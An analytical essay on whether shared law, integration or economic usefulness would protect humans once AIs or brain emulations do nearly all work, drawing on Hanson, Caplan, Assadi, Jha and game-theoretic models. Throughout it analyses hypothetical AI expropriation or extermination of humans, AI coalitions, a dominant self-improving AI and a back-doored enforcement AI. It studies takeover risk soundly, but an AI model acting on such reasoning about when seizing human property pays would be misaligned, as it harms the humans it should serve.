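# Whether Integration and Shared Institutions Protect a Minority That Has Become Economically Dispensable

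## The claim, and what would count as a test of it

Several economists and writers on artificial intelligence argue that humans could stay safe after machines outnumber them and do nearly all the paid work, provided that both live under the same laws and use the same markets and governments. This argument rests on a more general belief that a minority is hard to rob or kill if it lives among its neighbours and shares courts and markets with them, even when nobody needs its work. We can check that belief against records that economists, historians and political scientists have spent decades collecting, which cover riots, pogroms, expulsions and massacres, as well as places where none happened.

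Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the argument briefly in *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagines that engineers can scan a human brain and run a model with the same connections on a fast computer. He calls the result an "em", short for emulation. Once an employer can train one em for a job and copy it a million times, ems displace humans in most work. Humans keep what they already owned, such as land, shares and patents, and live on the income as retirees. In a passage that his colleague Bryan Caplan reprinted in a review for Econlib (2016), Hanson wrote that ems "may be reluctant to expropriate or exterminate ordinary humans" under two conditions. Ems would have to rely on the same laws, finance and politics as humans, or at least on ones "closely interconnected" with them, and they would have to keep "many direct social ties" to humans.

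Caplan thought even this cautious wording too hopeful, because ems think so fast that they live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance that at least one of n generations does so is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which comes to roughly 40% over the hundred or so generations in a human year. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry", and that he could say little about what might follow the year or two that the age of em would last. The exchange affects what a test has to show, because an arrangement that kept a minority safe for forty years would count as a success in most historical studies, but ems would live through forty years in about a week at the speed Caplan had in mind.

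### Mixing and common institutions

Hanson's two conditions amount to separate claims, that mixing protects a minority and that shared institutions do. Either could be true without the other. Two groups can vote in the same elections and use the same banks while living in separate quarters and never eating together. Neighbours can also intermarry for generations under a law that gives one side fewer rights.

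Hanson's own scenario separates integration from shared institutions. In *The Age of Em*, humans live far from the em cities. Replying later to a review by Steve Fuller, Hanson said nobody would forbid humans anything, but limited means would encourage them to move away from the places where ems cluster. They would still share financial, legal and political institutions with ems, as retirees now do with workers. Humans' protection in the book therefore depends mostly on these institutions, and their social ties with ems have to survive at a distance.

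Guive Assadi, a more recent defender of the idea, also starts from institutions. In episode *48* of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), he proposes giving AIs property rights so that they come to depend on the human system of property. But he also considers mixing in his essay *The case for AI property rights*, where he guesses that expropriation is more likely if a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs suddenly meets human society, and less likely if many kinds of AI grow up gradually inside organisations that also employ humans.

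The two claims need different evidence because they rely on different motives. Mixing is supposed to protect a minority through acquaintance and affection, or through the awkwardness of attacking a street where one's cousin lives. Common institutions are supposed to restrain people who feel nothing for the minority but fear for their own property. Hanson complained in *Retiring Humans*, another blog post, that many people think only empathy stops the rest of society from killing retirees and taking their belongings. A study that finds warmer feelings between groups in mixed neighbourhoods therefore supports the mixing claim but gives very little support to the institutional one.

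### Terms

Five terms recur throughout.

- *Integration* means that members of two groups live, work, marry and socialise together. Example: a block of flats where Hindu and Muslim families share a stairwell and attend one another's weddings.
- *Shared institutions* are the laws, courts, markets, associations, parties and governments that bind both groups. Example: a court that enforces a debt whether the lender or the borrower belongs to the minority.
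- *Complementarity* is a relation in which one group's work raises the value of the other's, so that each loses if the other goes. Example, from Saumitra Jha (2018), in *Trading for peace*: medieval Muslim traders in South Asia had access to Middle Eastern markets, which made Hindu producers' goods worth more.
- *Substitutability* is a relation in which two groups do the same work, so that each gains if the other goes. Example, from Sascha Becker and Luigi Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*: Jewish moneylenders in German regions that turned Protestant after 1517 found Christians competing with them.
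- A group is *economically dispensable* if others could lose its work at little or no cost to themselves. Example: a colony of pensioners who live on dividends and do no work for anyone in the next town.

Jha's model defines the middle pair exactly. N_A people produce good A and N_B people produce good B. Each producer of A earns P(N_A, N_B) − C, where P is what the product brings in and C is a fixed cost. P always falls as N_A rises, because people who make the same thing compete. The goods are complements if P rises with N_B and substitutes if it falls. Dispensability fits into this model as the case where N_B has no effect on what producers of A earn.

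This is not obviously a worse position than competition, since rivals can't win customers by driving out a group that has none. But a dispensable group may still have property, and in Jha's model an attacker who wins takes the victim's profits. If the group lived on investments, the attacker could take its wealth without losing any services. A dispensable group also need not be poor or powerless. Caplan objected to Hanson's description of humans as "marginalized" for this reason. Foragers who owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing would be fabulously rich and, he thought, in charge.

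### Harms

Studies of minorities measure several harms, with different perpetrators.

| Harm | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Riot | Crowds from two groups fight, or one crowd attacks, for hours or days | Civilians |
| Pogrom | A mob attacks a minority in one locality | Civilians, often while the authorities look on |
| Expulsion | A whole group has to leave the territory | A government |
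| Expropriation | A group loses its property without fair payment | A government by law, or anyone by force |
| Mass killing | Large numbers of defenceless civilians die by deliberate violence | Usually a state or a dominant group |
| Neglect | People go without food, care or policing that others receive | Often nobody in particular |

How scholars define their categories matters when comparing figures, because the categories vary even between one scholar's publications and will vary more between scholars. In George Mason University's *Schar School Study* (2024), the political scientist Meghan Garrity defines mass expulsion as a systematic government policy of removing an ethnic, racial, religious or national group without reviewing individual cases or recognising any right to return. Czechoslovakia did this to its Germans in 1945–46. Expulsion is meant to remove the group from an area, not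 to destroy it as a massacre is. Garrity (2023) adds two categories: control, which subjugates a group, and coercive assimilation, which erases its separate culture. But her article *Introducing the Government-Sponsored Mass Expulsion Dataset*, which covers 1900 to 2020, groups massacre with control and uses "annihilation" only for genocide.

Coercive assimilation is an awkward category for anyone who thinks mixing protects. A census taken afterwards would show a beautifully integrated population.

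A factor can also reduce the risk of one harm while increasing the risk of another. Mass expulsion, as Garrity defines it, requires a government that can find and move people. Riots are most likely where the police are weak or absent. A strong common state could therefore plausibly suppress riots and make expulsion feasible. Jha describes a similar reversal, in which a rich minority may pay the ruler for protection, giving the ruler a reason to let poorer locals attack the minority occasionally so that it pays more.

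Open borders can also either protect or endanger a minority, depending on its work. If its work complements the majority's, being welcome abroad makes its threat to leave credible and deters violence at home. If its work substitutes for the majority's, the same welcome makes it easier for competitors to drive the minority out. The question "Does X protect minorities?" therefore needs to specify which harm and which kind of minority.

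### How researchers test such claims

A common design compares towns within one country, which share a language and much of their history. Becker and Pascali did this for more than a thousand German cities and added a comparison over time. They asked whether persecution of Jews rose more in places that became Protestant than in places that stayed Catholic. The estimate has a simple form:

(Protestant after − Protestant before) − (Catholic after − Catholic before).

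The subtraction removes permanent differences between the two groups of cities and changes common to all of them. It still assumes that, without the Reformation, both groups would have changed in the same way. The Reformation changed sermons as well as lending, so any remaining difference could have a religious cause. Becker and Pascali therefore looked separately at cities where Jews were already established as moneylenders, expecting an economic cause to have a larger effect there, and found that the effect was larger.

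Researchers can also test the claim using plague and bad weather, which strike regardless of how well two groups get on. They take some feature that towns had beforehand, such as a minority with a useful trade, and ask whether violence rose less where that feature was present. The shock is close to random, but towns with useful minorities may have differed in many other ways. Such studies show how an arrangement holds up in an emergency, but they are a poorer guide to what happens when a group loses its usefulness over two generations.

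The usual unit of analysis for mass killing is the whole country. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's Early Warning Project uses public data and a statistical model to rank countries by the likelihood of a new episode, which it defines as government or non-government armed forces deliberately killing 1,000 or more civilians in the same country. Its December 2025 report ranked 168 countries and gave India a 7.5% chance of a new episode before the end of 2026, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*.

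*Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024-25*, from the Early Warning Project, reports that an average of one or two countries a year suffer a new episode of mass killing. Across 168 countries, that makes the yearly chance for a typical country about 1%, so there are few events on which to base the model. A variable can also predict killing without causing it. A country's score doesn't show which minority is in danger, or in which town. The Early Warning Project advises users to ask why its results differ from what experts expect.

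In a paired case study, a researcher instead picks two cities of similar size and ethnic make-up, one with a history of riots and one without, and reconstructs what people in each did when a rumour spread or a procession took the wrong street. This can reveal a mechanism that a regression would miss. But any two cities differ in many other ways, and the researcher already knew which one had riots when choosing them.

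### Where the tests mislead

Mixed places offer more targets for violence between groups, while a town with no minority has no riots against one, however intolerant it is. The size of this effect can be computed from the standard index of ethnic diversity, which Jha (2025) explains in *Breaking through the ethnic growth trap*. The index is one minus the sum of the squared population shares, or the chance that two random residents belong to different groups. It is 0.18 for a 90–10 split and 0.5 for a 50–50 split. If residents met at random and every meeting between groups carried the same small risk of violence, the evenly divided town would have almost three times as many incidents with no more hatred. The index also doesn't measure integration. A city whose two equal groups live on opposite sides of a wall scores 0.5, the same as one where they live in the same buildings.

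Violence can also cause segregation. Families move into mixed streets where they feel safe, and riots drive them back to their own quarters, so segregation and violence would be correlated even if segregation did no harm. Jha describes a larger loop, in which ethnic division contributes to conflict, conflict discourages investment, and the resulting poverty sustains the division. Researchers try to separate cause from effect by using features that a town acquired long before the violence, for reasons unrelated to it. A study's credibility often depends mainly on how well it does this.

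The choice of cases can also bias a test, because minorities that met with disaster are better known than those left in peace. James Fearon and David Laitin argued in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996) that journalists and scholars had given a false impression, since peace between ethnic groups is far more common than large-scale violence. For 36 African countries between independence and 1979, they counted twenty violent incidents between groups that did not control the state. By Jha's account, that is about five for every ten thousand pairs of groups that might have fought. The figure is a useful corrective, but it does not apply to conflict between a minority and those who control the state. Jha also cites a count by Fearon in which at least 14.1% of 709 minorities had taken part in significant rebellion against the state between 1945 and 1998.

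The last problem is that very few minorities in the historical record were truly dispensable, and better statistics will not change that. They were traders, lenders, artisans and labourers, and other people wanted either their services or their jobs. The German moneylenders lost an advantage and gained rivals, so their fate is evidence about what happens to a minority that others can replace, not one whose work is no longer needed.

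Groups that were dispensable to their conquerors tended to lack every other protection too. Assadi's most plausible example of a total expropriation that benefited the expropriators is nineteenth-century Tasmania. The islanders shared no legal system with the colonists, had no authorities who could negotiate, and were hopelessly outmatched in war, so we cannot tell from their destruction which of these disadvantages was fatal. Retired people are a closer comparison in one respect, because they have property and others do without their labour. But workers expect to grow old themselves, which gives them a reason to protect the retired. Hanson concedes that ems do not expect to become human, so ems would lack that reason.

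There are three competing explanations of this record. The first is that shared law protects a minority. Hanson and Assadi hold this view, as does the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose *Give AIs a stake in the future* compares humans among AIs to senior citizens supported by working taxpayers. The second is that usefulness protects a minority. Jha's model is an example, as is Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which bases peace between humans and AIs on repeated trade that benefits both. The third is that power protects a minority, and that rights outlast power only briefly. A reader commenting on Patel's essay wrote that groups which lost all economic power but kept political power seem "rare or nonexistent". All three views predict much the same outcome for a minority that has useful work, the vote and access to the courts. They disagree about a minority that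 has kept its property and legal rights after its work has lost all value and its political influence has begun to decline.

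## The view that shared law protects people who have nothing left to sell

Robin Hanson argued in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, that shared law can protect people who have nothing left to sell. He had asked his students what kind of robots they would like to live with, and most wanted short, stupid, short-lived ones that would be easy to kill. Two dozen experts at a workshop were more willing to accept impressive machines, but most of them agreed that the machines must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had overlooked the importance of living under shared law.

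Hanson asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. He expected people to go where they had friends, where others would pay for their skills, where goods were cheap, and where they had little reason to fear theft or violence. Hardly anyone would choose by comparing national surveys of values. A retiree would care less about the market for skills but would want everything else on the list. Hanson compared humans to working migrants while robots are not vastly more capable than people, and to retirees after that. By then humans would have little to offer, and would mainly need robots to be law-abiding enough to respect their property.

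This view depends on robots using the same law with humans as they use among themselves. If robots had their own courts and dealt with humans under a separate treaty, they could abandon the treaty without affecting any contract between robots. Under a single law, they would have to remove humans' protection by writing an exception into the rules that protect their own property.

Dwarkesh Patel asks for more than Hanson does. He wants AIs to accept taxation as well as property rights, so that governments can pay humans a basic income. Workers fund the pensions of people they have never met because becoming outlaws or emigrating would leave them worse off, and he expects AIs to pay taxes for the same reason. At the start, humans own the computers, the factories and the power contracts. An AI that leases these will grow faster than one that tries to build a civilisation in the desert, so the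 AIs that stay will outcompete those that leave. The same reasoning limits what humans can demand, since AIs facing a 99% tax or a ban on working would do better to leave.

Patel's argument better explains why AIs would join the human system than why they would stay in it after buying the factories. Tax-funded income is also easier to lose than property. A landowner is safe as long as others do nothing, but someone on a basic income needs a government to collect and pay out the money every year. AIs with enough political influence could end the payments through ordinary legislation, without seizing anyone's property.

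### Assadi's argument, step by step

Assadi explains the mechanism that Hanson left implicit. In a conversation with Daniel Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he pointed out that if nobody owned houses, he would have to go door to door every day looking for an empty one. Ownership also rewards effort, because a restaurant owner who keeps the profits has more reason to clean the floors than a manager on a fixed salary. Both benefits depend on what people expect of one another, so Assadi calls secure property a *focal point*, a rule that everyone follows because they expect everyone else to follow it. Driving on the left is a simple example, since no driver gains by switching sides alone.

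When a group's property is seized, everyone who sees it happen has to wonder who will be next. Frightened people work and invest less, so there is less to buy, and even those who are never robbed suffer.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, he estimates at roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could legally take this wealth by amending the constitution to strip Alaskans of all rights, and they would easily win a civil war. He thinks they refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because other Americans would then stop trusting that their own property was safe.

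The example is a thought experiment, and Alaska has several protections at once. Filan objected that Alaskans would fight back, and that he could easily imagine himself in their position. The gain would also be small. A trillion dollars shared among the other Americans comes to around $3,000 each, so even slight worry about their own houses and savings would outweigh it. Humans would be a much more tempting target if they still owned most of the world.

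Assadi cites Russia after 1917 as evidence that lost confidence ruins an economy. The Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and tried to abolish private trade. By the figures he gave Filan, industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, and Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. Part of the collapse was due to the civil war Russia was fighting at the time. The Russian case is good evidence that an economy needs secure property. But the policy threatened nearly every owner in the country, so the case does not show that robbing one identifiable group would frighten all the others, as Assadi's argument requires.

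Assadi then argues that this reasoning holds even if AIs no longer need human labour. It doesn't require humans to be useful to the AIs, or the AIs to like them, share their values, fear them or trade with them. If humans became pure rentiers, living entirely on income from property, taking that property would still weaken the rule on which the AIs' own wealth depends. Assadi differs here from Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who assume that AIs will keep wanting to buy human work.

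He also denies that respect for property is a human instinct that machines might lack. Among hunter-gatherers, a skilled hunter who refuses to share his kill faces ridicule, then ostracism and sometimes murder. Large societies adopted property because it solved a coordination problem, so an AI with very different values would have the same reason to keep it. Even a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, could earn wages to buy paperclips, and would weigh that option against the risks of revolution. But the hunter-gatherer example shows that a society can coordinate on a rule that gives individual owners very little, and keep it for a very long time.

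### Who would be next?

Filan's main objection was that AIs could distinguish themselves from humans by who still works, so excluding unproductive people from the law's protection need not alarm anyone who is still working.

Assadi answered by imagining an economy with three kinds of AI, from A, the weakest, to C, the strongest. A may be useful today, but it can expect to fall behind too. It will then own property while nobody wants its work, "in exactly the same position as the humans", and it will regret having helped to establish that others may liquidate the useless. Assadi added that AIs might even want to retire, though he did not want to rely on this.

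This makes the protection depend on continued progress of a particular kind. An AI has to expect that newer models will replace it, and that it will still exist, own property and care about it afterwards. An AI that could upgrade itself indefinitely would have no reason to worry about being replaced. Assadi replied that if upgrades can keep AIs useful, they might do the same for humans. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade because engineers can design them for it, unlike the human brain.

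Assadi thought that even AIs so far ahead that they never expect to be obsolete might fear a "general strike". Filan imagined a workforce made up of 60% the best AIs, 40% weaker AIs and no humans. If the best AIs rob the humans, the weaker ones may refuse to work for the same wages. The best AIs could respond by destroying the strikers and running copies of themselves on the captured computers, an option that no human conqueror has had. Assadi suggested that the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first, though neither man claimed to know whether that would be easy. He also argued that an economy may always need small, cheap models for repetitive jobs, in which case the victors would just have to replace the ones they had destroyed.

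### The conditions Assadi sets

The argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by moving to a different focal point. Assadi considers three alternatives.

One case is a world with a single dominant AI. An agent that can do everything by itself has nobody to coordinate with or frighten, so it gains nothing from leaving humans their property. Assadi thinks this would probably require AI to improve its own software explosively. He borrows a test from a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who ask how many times software efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles. If the number is above one, each improvement speeds up the next, and if it is below one, the process dies out. In January 2026 Assadi judged from noisy estimates that there was about an even chance the number had recently been above one. But supplies of chips and data were growing over the same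 years, and they could not grow much during a sudden explosion, so he put the chance of such an explosion at 5–10%.

He expects instead that AIs will surpass humans one skill at a time, so for a long while they will need human organisations and will acquire property inside them. When human labour becomes obsolete, he thinks, AIs will be "stuck with" the property system they joined.

Assadi doubts that AIs will coordinate so well that they no longer need property rules. According to bargaining theory, even perfectly rational parties may fail to agree because they hide what they know or cannot commit to keeping an agreement. Some writers expect AIs to solve the commitment problem by showing each other their code, but neural networks are too opaque for anyone to tell from inspecting them whether an AI will keep a promise. Two AIs could jointly build a third, which Assadi calls a "treaty bot",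 to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

Assadi thinks a large gap in skill would not remove this protection either, because Amazon leaves a man selling ice cream on the beach alone even though he could hardly understand its contracts or software. Filan preferred to compare humans with animals. Assadi answered with an example from Katja Grace, that people would happily pay ants to clean pipes if ants could understand an offer. Filan then raised the example of pigs, which people keep eating even though they could worry that future AIs will treat humans the same way.

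Assadi replied that animals don't themselves follow a rule against killing. Assadi added that most people have never thought about the example they are setting for AIs, whereas every AI will know that more capable AIs are coming. Filan observed that people who work on AI risk have thought about AIs, yet most of them still aren't vegetarians. This is only an impression of one community, but it counts against the idea that beings restrain themselves towards the weak as soon as they foresee someone stronger.

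The alternative that bears most directly on a dispensable minority is a system of property rights for AIs only. AIs would need only a shared understanding that humans don't count, not superhuman skill or a dominant AI. Assadi answers that the world can be divided in countless natural ways and that most divisions never lead to war, let alone extermination. He reads the colonial record in India and North America as evidence that total seizure is rare and seldom profitable, with Tasmania as the most plausible exception. He thinks a legal system that treats every AI as a slave would make "AIs against humans" an obvious dividing line. Slave revolts have led to indiscriminate killing of free people, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the deaths of all the French. Giving AIs rights would remove their shared grievance.

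It would not remove the line between humans and machines, however. Everyone has to be able to recognise a focal point without discussion, and it is easier to recognise whether an owner is a human or a machine than whether it is a type B or type C AI. Assadi's case therefore depends on AIs believing that a rule limited to humans today might later be extended to AIs.

He guessed in the interview that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement would be 5–10% even if people followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. Much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that a single AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, very quickly outgrows the rest of the economy.

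### Citizens and the ruler

Political scientists had already studied the similar question of why a ruler with an army would respect anyone's rights. Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, a ruler decides whether to rob someone, and two groups, A and B, then decide simultaneously whether to challenge him or give in. The ruler needs the support of only one group to survive, so he falls only if both challenge him.

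To see the difficulty, suppose the ruler takes 4 from group A. Challenging the ruler costs each group that joins 1, and A recovers its 4 only if both A and B join. A would join if B did, since losing 1 is better than losing 4. But B would pay 1 to recover someone else's property. If the game is played only once, B doesn't join, so A gives in and the ruler keeps the money.

Repetition can change this. Suppose the ruler would choose his victim each year by tossing a coin, and that once B abandons A, neither group ever helps the other again. Abandoning A would then lose B 4 every second year on average, or 2 a year, which is equivalent to losing about 40 today at a discount rate of 5%. Helping A would lose B only 1. If the ruler expects both groups to resist, he leaves them alone and neither group loses anything.

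But Weingast also found a much worse equilibrium, in which the ruler robs A every time, keeps B's support, and nobody gains by changing course alone. If the ruler gives B 1 of the 4 he takes, B would lose by defending A, and A can't win without B. This is just as stable as the equilibrium in which everyone's rights are safe. A constitution can help citizens reach the better outcome by stating in advance which acts they will all resist, but such agreements don't appear whenever people need them. In *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, Weingast (2005) observed that constitutions often come out of crises, with England's Glorious Revolution as one of his main examples.

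If humans take the place of A, weaker AIs the place of B and the strongest AIs the place of the ruler, the weaker AIs have less reason to help than B did. B helped A partly because it wanted A's help later, but humans who could contribute nothing to a fight would have no help to withdraw. B also faced the same coin toss as A, whereas the weaker AIs have no losses of their own to prevent if everyone can see that the strongest AIs rob only humans. They would then defend humans only if they thought that the strongest AIs would go on to rob others, or that other AIs would take their silence as a sign that nobody would be defended.

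AIs might still hesitate to take human property. *The logic of commitment*, a chapter on the rule of law and democracy, argues that citizens who drop a law when it becomes inconvenient damage their ability to rely on one another when they need the law enforced. But this commitment to law also keeps bad laws in place. If AIs took human property by a proper constitutional amendment, the same commitment would then protect the new owners.

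### When a coalition spares its weakest member

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) formalizes the fear of being next. In its model, each person has a fixed amount of power, measured in guns. In the simplest version, any group with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else and divide a pie among its members in proportion to their power. Nobody can make a binding promise, so the survivors may turn on one another afterwards.

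Two survivors can last only if they are exactly equal, because otherwise the stronger one eliminates the weaker. Three can last even if they are unequal, for example with powers of 3, 4 and 5. The players with 3 and 4 could join forces against the player with 5, but the player with 3 refuses because the player with 4 would eliminate him next. Every other alliance fails for the same reason, so all three survive, including the weakest.

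However, weakness does not protect a player in general. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider four players with powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10. The players with 4, 7 and 10 can form a lasting trio, because 10 is less than 4 and 7 together. They can therefore eliminate the player with 2 without endangering themselves, and they do. With powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the strongest player is eliminated instead.

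In this model, a group with almost no power is safe only when the others are so evenly balanced that its small power decides which side is stronger. Another invented example that satisfies the rules has players with powers of 2, 8, 12 and 21. If the player with 2 disappeared, the player with 21 would outweigh the players with 8 and 12 combined and could eliminate them both, so those two have to keep the weakest player in the game. They can't join with the weakest to remove the strongest, because the player with 12 would then eliminate the other two. But if the weakest player's power fell below 1, the strongest would have a majority and could eliminate everyone else.

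Assadi could fairly object that the model leaves out what matters most to him. The size of the pie is fixed, so no output is lost when frightened owners stop investing. Power is fixed too, so no player has to worry about becoming weaker with age. His AIs hold back because they don't know where they will rank in the future, but the model's players, with 4, 7 and 10, already know where they will.

### How much fear is enough?

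We can combine these considerations in a simple illustration. An AI owner earns an income of y every year and discounts the future at a rate r, so its property is worth y/r today. By joining in a seizure of human wealth it would raise its income by a fraction g. The seizure would also create a yearly risk q that the AI itself loses everything. An income that might stop at any time with yearly risk q is worth as much as a safe one discounted at r + q. The AI therefore refrains if

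(1 + g)y / (r + q) < y / r,

which simplifies to g < q/r.

With r at 5% and q at 0.5%, the limit is g = 0.1. If humans hold a share h of all wealth and the AIs divide it in proportion to what they already own, then g = h/(1 − h), and humans are safe while they hold less than about 9% of the total. At a discount rate of 5%, the yearly risk needed to protect humans rises steeply with their share:

| Humans' share of all wealth | Gain to each AI owner (g) | Yearly risk (q) needed to deter it |
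|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.26% |
| 9% | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 1.7% |
| 50% | 1 | 5% |
| 90% | 9 | 45% |

Even a small fear of the consequences is enough to stop others from seizing a minority's wealth when that wealth is a minor part of the economy, which is also why the Alaska example is so persuasive. But humans start out owning nearly everything. They would be in danger if their work lost its value before their share of wealth shrank, and the danger would last until they were relatively poor.

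Humans would be safer if a seizure also reduced output. If it cut every AI's income by 5%, because others worked and invested less, the safe share would rise from 9% to about 14%. But if AIs agreed that taking from humans set no precedent for taking from AIs, q would be zero. In this calculation, only any lost output and the cost of a fight would then protect humans, however little they owned.

The formula also describes a choice AIs make together. If the others are going to seize human property anyway, a single AI faces the extra risk whether or not it joins in, so it may as well take its share. Filan raised a related worry with Assadi. Each AI might have only a 0.5% chance of seizing anything, but once one did, the rest would have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police one another.

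### Caplan's objection

Bryan Caplan objects that the same 0.5% risk, applied to each generation of ems, compounds to about 40% over a hundred generations, or one human year. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he had offered a hope and few guarantees.

In his second response on *The Age of Em*, Caplan wrote "Never mind 'guarantees'" and asked whether his arithmetic was wrong, and if so why. He now described humans as likely to be wiped out within a year, which goes further than his calculation, since that was about expropriation and gave a chance below one half. The chance passes one half at 139 generations and reaches 63% at two hundred. Still, Hanson had not answered the basic point. To keep the total risk over a hundred generations below 10%, each generation's risk would have to be about 0.1% or less.

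The weakest part of Caplan's calculation is the assumption that every generation faces the same independent risk. The institutions might instead be either sound or unsound from the outset. Suppose shared law is equally likely to remove the danger completely or to leave a risk of 1% per generation. The risk in the first generation is then 0.5%, as Caplan assumed. But the cumulative risk is about 32% over a hundred generations and can never exceed 50%, while Caplan's method gives more than 99% after a thousand generations. In this case, the long-run danger depends mostly on whether the institutions are sound to begin with.

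In a short summary of his views in June 2016, Caplan predicted that the risk to humans would rise over time, because within a few of their own generations ems would develop "a radically separate identity and social network". Ems would vastly outnumber humans, who would contribute nothing to the economy but still own most of its wealth. This puts humans near the bottom of the table above. Caplan limited his warning to machines with human-like minds. If AIs turned out to be psychologically robot-like, he expected humans to keep their property and stay in charge of politics and business.

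## The view that being useful is what protects

The AIs Assadi describes leave human property alone because they worry about their own. On the second view, they do so for the more direct reason that they would lose something if humans were gone. People don't want to drive out the only baker in town, because they will want bread next week. But many useful minorities, such as the Chinese in Indonesia and South Asians in East Africa, have suffered repeated violence. Jha therefore asked what kind of trade protects a weak group, and for how long.

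### Jha's model

Jha imagines a town with two groups. Locals have nowhere better to go, while non-locals, such as immigrant merchants, could earn a living elsewhere. In the case closest to that of a trading minority, the non-locals are also weaker in a fight. Each year everyone first chooses whether to stay or leave, and those who stay choose whether to produce. Chance then pairs each person with another, and each decides whether to attack. An attacker expects to gain

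G = F(s)P − D,

where s is the attacker's advantage in armed strength, F(s) is the chance of winning, P is the victim's profit for the year, and D is the damage the attacker suffers whether or not he wins. If F is 0.9, P is 10 and D is 4, an attack yields 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. This leaves out the risk that a victim who fights back will take the attacker's own profit, which Jha adds in an appendix.

In a town that lasted only one year, an attack that gained the attacker 5 would be worth making. Over many years, he also loses the income the victim would have brought him. Suppose that each non-local raises a local's income by g a year, and that a victim leaves after one attack and never returns. With a discount factor of 0.9, money due in a year is worth 90% of the same money today. Losing g every year from the next year on therefore costs the attacker 0.9g + 0.81g + …, or 9g in total. Peace holds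 if 9g is at least 5, so g has to be at least about 0.56. Jha's own inequality includes the loss in the year of the attack, which lowers the figure to 0.5.

For any discount factor δ, the condition for peace is

F(s)P − D ≤ δg / (1 − δ).

The left side is a one-off prize, while the right side grows without limit as δ approaches 1, unless g is zero. This is the reasoning behind Jha's Proposition 1, which assumes that attackers would benefit from a single attack and that victims would rather leave than be attacked repeatedly. Under these assumptions, peace among people who care enough about the future can last if and only if the two groups are complements. Patience can't sustain peace without some gain from trade, but even a tiny gain is enough if the attackers are patient enough.

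If the groups compete, g is negative and patience strengthens the incentive to attack, because the attacker gets rid of a rival for good as well as taking his profit. Jha points out that, ironically, political stability can increase the incentive for ethnic cleansing by leading people to think further ahead.

### As the gains fall to zero

The same numbers show how a minority's position weakens as its work loses value to others.

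| Yearly gain from trade (g) | Discount factor needed to protect a profit of 10 | Largest profit that is safe at a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 24.4 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 14.4 |
| 0.56 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 6.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 4.9 |
| 0 | None is high enough | 4.4 |
| −0.25 (rivals) | None is high enough | 1.9 |

When g reaches zero, peace requires F(s)P to be no more than D. Under the second half of Proposition 1, which covers this case, patient people can live peacefully beside a group that adds nothing to their income if the group doesn't compete with them and even a single attack on it would be unprofitable. A dispensable minority is therefore safe in Jha's model only if it isn't worth robbing. To keep its profit of 10 and stay safe, the minority in the example would have to arm itself until attackers won only 40% of the time, or find a way to raise the damage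 from 4 to 9.

The model also understates the temptation to rob people who live on investments. Jha's attacker takes one year's profit, but someone who seizes shares or land gets the income from every later year too. At a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent income of 10 a year, starting now, is worth 100. An attack would then yield 0.9 × 100 − 4 = 86, and preventing it would take gains from trade of about 9.6 a year, almost as much as the owner's whole income.

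Usefulness to a society may not deter an individual either. Suppose a merchant's presence is worth 100 a year to a town of 1,000 people, who share the benefit equally. If one of them robs him of 5 and he leaves, the town loses 900 in present value, but the robber's share of that loss is only 0.9. For protection, the merchant must either be very valuable to the particular person who might attack him or live in a town that restrains its members.

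### What else a useful group needs

Jha adds that others must find the minority's contribution hard to copy or seize. If locals could learn the minority's trade for a one-off cost, patient locals would pay it, since the benefit lasts indefinitely. They would then compete with the minority and have a reason to drive it out. Land and machines can be seized and easily learned skills can be copied, so they give poor protection. A large trading network, such as the one Muslim merchants had in India's medieval ports, protects much better because nobody can seize it and it is very expensive to rebuild. An AI company that trains a system to do people's jobs is paying the one-off cost in Jha's model.

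The minority must also be able to withhold its work from an attacker. Merchants can do this by leaving. If they have nowhere to go and go on working after an attack, the attacker keeps all the gains from trade. People who can't leave can still work less, but a stronger group may force them to work unless it has trouble telling whether low output comes from idleness or bad luck.

Jha's example of such protection is cochineal, a red dye that indigenous people in colonial Mexico made from an insect. The insects died if the weather changed suddenly. When the Spanish tried to produce the dye on plantations, the crop failed and the workers blamed the weather. The Spanish eventually left production to indigenous peasants, mostly women. Jha and Alberto Diaz-Cayeros found that places producing cochineal were 7 percentage points more likely to have surviving indigenous communities, and had populations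 61% higher in 1790. Better farmland is unlikely to explain this, because the climate that suited cochineal was bad for staple crops.

Jha also cites broader evidence from Africa, in a dissertation by Jeon that compares ethnic groups that did the same work as their neighbours with groups that did different work, such as herders living among farmers. Between 1997 and 2012, farming minorities in herding areas had 70% fewer deaths from armed conflict and 35% fewer riots and protests than similar groups that competed with their neighbours. These are correlations, and people may settle among neighbours they already get on with. The comparison also doesn't show how a group would fare if its neighbours neither needed its work nor competed with it.

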